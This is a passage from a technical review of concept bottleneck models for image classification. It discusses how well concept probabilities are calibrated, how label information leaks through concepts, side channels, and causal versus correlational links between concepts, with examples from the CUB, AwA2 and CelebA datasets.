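For a concept that is present 90% of the time, the odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the model predicts 75%, whereas training with cross-entropy would give 90%. On this calculation, CPO has a built-in temperature of 2 and is underconfident even with unlimited data. The actual training also passes gradients through the sampling step, so the result may differ somewhat. Moving predictions towards 0.5 can offset the overconfidence of an overtrained network, but predictions closer to 0.5 also score better on the covering test whether or not they match any frequency.

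Piratla and colleagues tested a method modelled on ProbCBM, in which a normal distribution's mean and standard deviation are linear functions of a network's features. They compared the concepts it ranked as most uncertain with the top of a ground-truth ranking. The overlap ranged from 0.11 to 0.31 across three list lengths, where 1 means identical lists. However, they were testing epistemic uncertainty, whereas ProbCBM's spread is meant to measure ambiguity in the image.

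### Uncalibrated confidence can still help

Confidence scores can be useful without being calibrated, as long as they show which evidence is more reliable. Chatterjee and colleagues tested this by having language models name the class from a list of attributes. They used each source's raw confidence scores and did not assume that these were calibrated.

In the bird test, annotators' certainty marks improved the results. Another test used 80 pictures of four kinds of place, such as parks and supermarkets. A vision model chose ten attributes for each picture and scored how well each one matched. The table gives the macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) of three language models that were given the same attributes in random order.

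| Language model | No scores | Correct scores | Scores shuffled among the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The shuffled scores contain the same numbers, so most of the gain comes from matching each number to the right attribute. On skin lesions, where trained classifiers supplied the findings and their confidence, the gains ranged from 0.25 to 9.1 points. Models that also saw the image gained less, and on the birds their results changed by −0.06 to +2.07 points.

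The scores also helped predict whether the final answer was right, though how well depended on their source. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.8 for the places, at most 0.65 for the lesions, and close to 0.5 (chance) for the annotators' marks on birds. Chatterjee and colleagues neither trained nor tested a CBM. Their study suggests that a label predictor could use concept confidence, but it does not show that ProbCBM or the SCBM supplies the right kind of confidence.

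### Photographs unlike the training data

Vandenhirtz and colleagues measured calibration on test images from the same datasets as the training images. The closest evidence on concept probabilities under distribution shift is from models that compute labels from concepts by known rules. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) defines separate ECEs for concepts and labels, and evaluates both on digit tasks inside and outside the training distribution. Those models learn their concepts mainly from labels, so the results do not apply directly to a CBM with annotated concepts.

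Work on ordinary classifiers suggests that recalibration on familiar images does not ensure calibration on unfamiliar ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks for satellite images and fitted the temperature on clear images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one network's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Averaging several models helped only partly. A Gaussian-process classifier on top of the network roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

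*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recalibration worked well on familiar images and under mild corruption. It worked much less well as the corruption became severe, and sometimes left a network worse calibrated than before. It still worked well on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set with a milder shift.

A shared covariance has the same spread for every photograph, so it would have the same weakness as a fixed temperature. A per-input covariance could in principle widen on an unfamiliar bird. But the SCBM's loss only rewards a spread that fits the training images, so the network isn't trained to widen it on kinds of images it has never seen.

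## Whether the concepts and their learned dependencies are faithful

A concept probability can match observed frequencies and still come from the wrong part of a photograph. If every yellow warbler in a collection sits in a willow, a detector that responds to willow leaves can give "yellow belly" a well-calibrated probability. A faithful model must also base its prediction on the displayed concepts and dependencies, and these must match their names. It can fail in three ways: the label may depend on information other than the concepts, a concept score may come from something other than the named feature, and a link between two concepts may hold only in the training data.

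### Ways around the concepts

Each of the main model families leaves a different opening for information beyond the concept values.

| Model | Extra information the label can use | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| ProbCBM | Where each concept's vector lies in the directions that do not affect its probability | The label loss never reaches the concept predictor, and a small penalty discourages information about the image |
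| ECBM | A direct energy between photograph and class | Nothing |
| SCBM | How often each combination of 0/1 values appears among the samples | The concept loss |

Of these models, ECBM leaves the most room for the label to bypass the concepts, because its direct energy scores the label from the image itself. Without that energy, label accuracy is 8.6 percentage points lower on CUB and 16.8 points lower on CelebA, which suggests that it changes the label on at least that share of the photographs in each dataset.

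Xu and colleagues ran their own leakage test by training on only some of the concept groups. A model that stays accurate with few concepts must be getting label information elsewhere. The accuracy of a "hard" version of ECBM rose gradually as they added groups, and they conclude that ECBM leaks less. But an ordinary ECBM should stay accurate throughout because of its direct energy, so the test is weak evidence about leakage in the ordinary model.

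The SCBM's label predictor receives only sampled 0/1 values, but extra information can still leak through the concept probabilities because the model trains its two parts together and averages the label over many samples. For example, the cats and dogs of the first section all have fur and a tail, but training could make "tail" slightly less probable for cats and "fur" slightly less probable for dogs.

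| Sampled concepts | Share of samples, cat photograph | Share of samples, dog photograph | Label predictor's probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and tail | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Fur only | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Tail only | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The average probability of "cat" is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55% on a cat photograph and 45% on a dog photograph. The model therefore labels every animal correctly, even though the true concepts do not distinguish cats from dogs and every displayed concept probability is at least 90%.

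The concept loss penalizes this leak. In this example, the leak raises the concept loss by −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and lowers the label loss by 0.095. With equal weights, no amount of leakage lowers the total loss. If the label loss has twice the weight, the total is lowest when the predicted probability of a tail on cats is 67%. The autoregressive CBM has no such incentive to leak, because its two parts are trained separately.

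### A side channel with a switch

Havasi and colleagues propose a separate channel for the extra information. They add unnamed 0/1 concepts z to a hard CBM, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for CUB, and train them only to help predict the label. The user can turn this side channel on or off. When it is on, the model infers z from the input. When it is off, a small extra network predicts z from the named concepts, so the label depends on the input only through the concepts the user can see.

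They tested this by training on only some of the concept groups. The model was as accurate as a jointly trained soft CBM when the side channel was on, and as accurate as a model that never had a side channel when it was off. The side channel therefore seems to carry the same information that a soft CBM leaks. Corrections worked as well as in a model with the full concept list, except on CUB with only one or two groups.

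The two modes also give a measure of how much the concept list leaves out. The completeness score is

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a collection has equally many cats, dogs, trout and salmon, and "fur" is the only concept. Naming the species takes 2 bits. The concept supplies 1 bit, since it separates mammals from fish, and the photograph supplies both, so C = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the photograph adds nothing to the concepts.

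In practice, both terms come from trained models:

$$C \approx \frac{H(y) + \ell_{\text{off}}}{H(y) + \ell_{\text{on}}}$$

Here H(y) is the entropy of the label, and ℓ is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the true label in each mode. If the side channel trains badly, the two values of ℓ are nearly equal, so the score is close to 1 no matter how poor the concept list is.

On CUB, the score reached 1 before the accuracy of predictions from the true concepts peaked. Havasi and colleagues explain that a concept such as belly colour may identify the species but be out of frame. Predictions improve when a user supplies that concept, but a photograph that doesn't show the belly holds no information that the other concepts lack. A score of 1 therefore does not mean that the listed concepts are enough to identify the species.

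Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, score a trained model by the share of inputs that get the same label with the side channel on and off. Unlike Havasi and colleagues, they turn the channel off by replacing z with values that depend on neither the input nor the concepts. For an example score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives 56% to 64%.

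They report that models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on their side channels, and that penalizing disagreement between the two modes reduces this reliance and makes corrections more effective. A model may rely on its side channel even when the concepts are sufficient. For example, if a species has exactly one of two markings, a linear label predictor cannot compute "one but not both" from the concepts and will use the side channel instead. The score would also work for ECBM if the direct class energies were replaced with their averages over the training photographs. The score does not detect leakage within the concept scores.

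### Measuring what the concept scores carry

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the label once the true concepts c are known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

In the cats and dogs example, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the animal. If the soft scores reveal the animal, no uncertainty remains and the leakage is 1 bit. The two entropies are estimated with two classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true and predicted concepts together, and both are calibrated by temperature scaling.

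On synthetic data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates followed the true trend in nearly all settings, most reliably with boosted decision trees. Some estimates on small datasets were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. The measure also behaved as expected on jointly trained soft CBMs.

For an SCBM, the measured leakage depends on whether ĉ is the concept probabilities or a single 0/1 sample. In the example above, the probabilities reveal the animal and leak 1 bit, while a single sample reveals it only one time in ten and leaks 0.1 bits. Since the model averages over many samples, the 1-bit figure describes it better.

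Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separately measure how much more information the learned concepts carry about the label, and about one another, than the true concepts do. They found substantial leakage in CEMs at every setting they tried. By their definition, hard CBMs have no leakage, because the concept predictor is trained without the label and the label predictor receives only 0/1 values. But if a detector misses tails more often on dogs than on cats, its 0/1 errors also carry information about the label. This fits the finding of Mahinpei and colleagues that hard concepts can leak. SCBMs fall outside Parisini and colleagues' definition of a hard CBM because their concept and label predictors are trained jointly.

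One example of leakage between concepts is a cancer model whose score for tumour grade (how aggressive the cells look) also carries information about stage (how far the cancer has spread), although doctors define and assess the two separately. SCBMs, ECBMs and autoregressive CBMs share information between concepts on purpose. Under one definition, this is leakage only if the learned concepts predict one another better than the true concepts do.

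Parisini and colleagues also explain why an intervention curve is a poor test for leakage. A model leaks if correcting its concepts makes its label predictions less accurate, but it may still leak if they become more accurate.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several joint CBMs independently and combined the concept predictor of one with the label predictor of another. If a concept predictor encoded information in a way that only its own label predictor could use, this swap would lower label accuracy. On CUB, it lowered the standard joint CBM's accuracy by only 0.49 points.

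When the weight of the concept loss was lowered on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, the models still predicted the label almost perfectly, but their accuracy after exchanging concept predictors and their agreement with the true concepts both dropped to chance. The test cannot detect a shortcut that all the models share. In the paper's example, if wings always appear against a blue background, every concept predictor may learn to look for blue, and exchanging the predictors then does not lower accuracy.

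### Removing the extra information, or keeping it

Galliamov and colleagues add a penalty on the information that the concepts carry about the image. With image features Z, they maximise

$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C)$$

where X is the input, C the concepts, Y the label and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies to all information about the image, including whatever makes a concept score correct, so β has to be small.

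They train two versions. In the printed formula for the first, β appears only in a factor 1 − β in front of the concept terms. Raising β therefore lowers the weight of the concept loss relative to the label loss, which in ordinary joint training increases leakage. The second version keeps an explicit estimate of I(X; C). They applied both to ProbCBM and the autoregressive CBM, with these label accuracies:

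| Data | Model | No penalty | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | ProbCBM | 71.8% | 74.1% | 73.4% |
| CUB | Autoregressive CBM | 76.1% | 77.7% | 77.4% |
| AwA2 | ProbCBM | 88.0% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| AwA2 | Autoregressive CBM | 88.4% | 87.6% | 87.9% |

The gains are clear on CUB and absent on AwA2. They are not evidence of less leakage, because removing leaked information would normally lower label accuracy. However, Galliamov and colleagues separately report that leakage fell substantially.

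*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage is the wrong goal because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list lacks "scales", a model restricted to the listed concepts may be unable to identify reptiles. On CUB with shortened lists, independently trained soft CBMs lost more accuracy than jointly trained ones, which can leak. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds well to corrections. To achieve this, it proposes adding a label loss computed with every concept corrected to the training objective.

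The paper sorts the case against leakage into three claims. The first is that corrections may erase hidden information and so have unpredictable effects, which the proposed training is meant to prevent. The second is that users cannot reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts never explains the label fully, with or without leakage. The third is that leakage may encourage shortcuts and make corrections fail on unfamiliar data. He accepts this concern but says shortcuts are a problem of neural networks in general.

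The second reply is the weakest. Without leakage, a model given only "fur" and "tail" assigns cat and dog 50% each, and the user can see why. With leakage, it predicts "cat" for reasons the user cannot see. The reply is persuasive for users who want an accurate label and a way to correct it, but much less so for those who must justify a decision. Espinosa Zarlenga co-introduced CEM, so he has a stake in the question. A side channel with a switch gives much of the same accuracy and keeps the extra information separate from the concepts.

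### Seeing the belly or recognising the bird

Even if a model predicts the label only from concept scores, the prediction is no use if those scores reflect something other than the concepts. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) points out that concept labels usually indicate whether a feature is present but not where, so models aren't told during training which part of the image to use. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* recounts that Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score, to show in 2021 that CBMs may base their concepts on spurious correlations.

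CUB makes this worse because it labels concepts by species rather than by image, so a model can be penalised for a correct prediction. Male red-winged blackbirds are black and females are streaky brown. If most of the photographs show males, the species is labelled black, and predicting brown for a female counts as an error.

Under this labelling, a model can get all 112 concepts right by identifying the species and copying its profile. ECBM's direct energy predicts the right species for 82.5% of the photographs. Looking up each predicted species in a table of the 200 profiles would give an overall concept accuracy of at least 82.5%, compared with the 71.3% that ECBM reaches with its concept networks.

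The errors fit this interpretation. The last column shows the average number of wrong concepts among photographs with at least one error. In TravelingBirds, each species has its own kind of background in the training photographs, and the pairing changes in the test photographs.

| Model and test photographs | Concept accuracy | Overall concept accuracy | Wrong concepts per photograph with any error |
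|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, CUB | 96.4% | 36.4% | 6.3 |
| CEM, CUB | 96.5% | 39.6% | 6.5 |
| ECBM without the direct energy, CUB | 96.8% | 68.0% | 11.2 |
| ECBM, CUB | 97.3% | 71.3% | 10.5 |
| ECBM, TravelingBirds | 94.5% | 41.6% | 10.5 |

ECBM predicts all of a photograph's concepts correctly far more often than the CBM does, but when it makes a mistake, it gets about ten concepts wrong at once. A model that picked the wrong species and copied that species' concept profile would produce the same pattern. With misleading backgrounds, twice as many photographs have errors, but the number of errors on each of them stays the same. These results support the explanation that ECBM copies species profiles, but they don't prove it, because difficult photographs could also produce clusters of errors.

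AwA2, which also assigns concept labels by class, provides more direct evidence. Its 85 concepts include "fast", which isn't visible in a photograph of a resting animal. A plain CBM still predicts all 85 correctly on 80.3% of the images, which it can do only by recognising the animal.

On CelebA, where each face has its own concept labels, ECBM's lead nearly disappears. Its overall concept accuracy is 47.8%, compared with 47.3% for ProbCBM, the best of the other models. This is what one would expect if the large gain on CUB came from recognising species, but other explanations are possible:

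- CelebA's eight concepts form only 28 pairs and may have little to do with one another, so even a perfect model of their dependence might gain little.
- The baselines on CUB were probably weak, since a hard CBM with longer training came close to ECBM there without any links between concepts.
- Labels that belong to the class do not guarantee a large gain. On AwA2, ECBM leads the best other model by only five points, although the others start from a much higher level there.

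Scoring the models against the CUB annotators' original answers for each photograph would help distinguish between these explanations. The answers are noisy, but a model that copies species profiles would lose accuracy on birds that differ from their species' profile.

### Links that hold only in familiar data

Models that link concepts learn which concepts go together from the same labels. Heidemann and colleagues found that high correlation between concepts increases the risk that a model cannot tell them apart. For example, if breast and belly were both yellow or both not yellow in 98% of CUB's 5,994 training photographs, a model could learn which label belongs to which part only from the remaining 120 or so. A belly detector that looked at the breast would be right 98% of the time. Heidemann and colleagues report promising first results from weighting the loss. One way to do this is to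 give those 120 photographs more weight.

*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) varied the correlation between concepts in a dataset and found that corrections improved accuracy more as the correlation rose. Spreading a correction to related concepts may therefore help most when the concept detectors are hardest to trust. The paper also found that the concept representations of leading models were not stable or robust and did not capture the relationships between concepts.

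A learned link can also be correct for the training data and wrong elsewhere. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients who arrive late, and 80% of its high-grade tumours are at an advanced stage. At a screening clinic, which finds tumours earlier, the share is 30%. If a scan leaves the stage unclear and a doctor confirms a high grade, an independent model keeps its probability of an advanced stage at 50%, while a model with the learned link raises it to 80%. The table gives the expected Brier score for the stage, where lower is better.

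| | Hospital | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced stage among high-grade tumours | 80% | 30% |
| Brier score, independent concepts | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, learned link | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The link helps in the hospital but does more harm than good in the clinic, even though the doctor's answer is correct in both. In the yellow-breasted chat example, the same harm affected a single unusual bird. After a distribution shift, the harm affects most of the patients, and testing on data from the original hospital would not reveal it.

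### Correlation and cause

On familiar data, correcting a concept requires only correlation between concepts. When a user confirms that the bird in a photograph has a yellow breast, a yellow belly becomes more likely, whatever the reason for the link. Predicting what would happen if something changed requires knowing the causal relationships. Havasi and colleagues state that their model can correct a wrong concept but cannot be used to determine what the label would have been had the concept been different.

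The running example of the SCBM shows what a covariance leaves open. The logits for breast and belly each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. For simplicity, let both means be 0. At least two causal stories produce exactly these numbers:

- The bird's primary colour affects both parts. Each logit is a shared term with variance 0.8 plus its own noise with variance 0.2.
- The colour of the breast affects that of the belly. The belly logit is 0.8 times the breast logit plus noise with variance 0.36.

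If someone observes a breast logit of 2, the belly's mean rises to 1.6 in both stories. If someone dyes the breast yellow, setting its logit to 2, the belly's mean stays at 0 in the first story and rises to 1.6 in the second. The covariance matrix is the same in both stories, so it does not determine which answer is right.

A structural causal model can. It consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each variable in terms of its causes. The difference also matters to a user who wants to remove a wrong link. In an SCBM, setting only the covariance between breast and belly to 0 made the matrix invalid. In the first story, extended to the crown, the user would delete the arrow from primary colour to belly. The belly would then lose its links to both other parts, breast and crown would stay linked to each other, and the covariance matrix would be valid. Someone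 who knows what differs between two hospitals could likewise change only the equation affected and keep the rest.

*DiConStruct* (2024) produces explanations of this kind. It trains a separate model to imitate an already trained classifier and explain each prediction with a structural causal model over named concepts and a score for each concept's contribution. The imitation can be inaccurate, and the causal graph can also misrepresent how the concepts are related in the world. Both accounts of the yellow bird fit the same photographs equally well, so choosing between them takes an experiment or knowledge of how birds get their colours.
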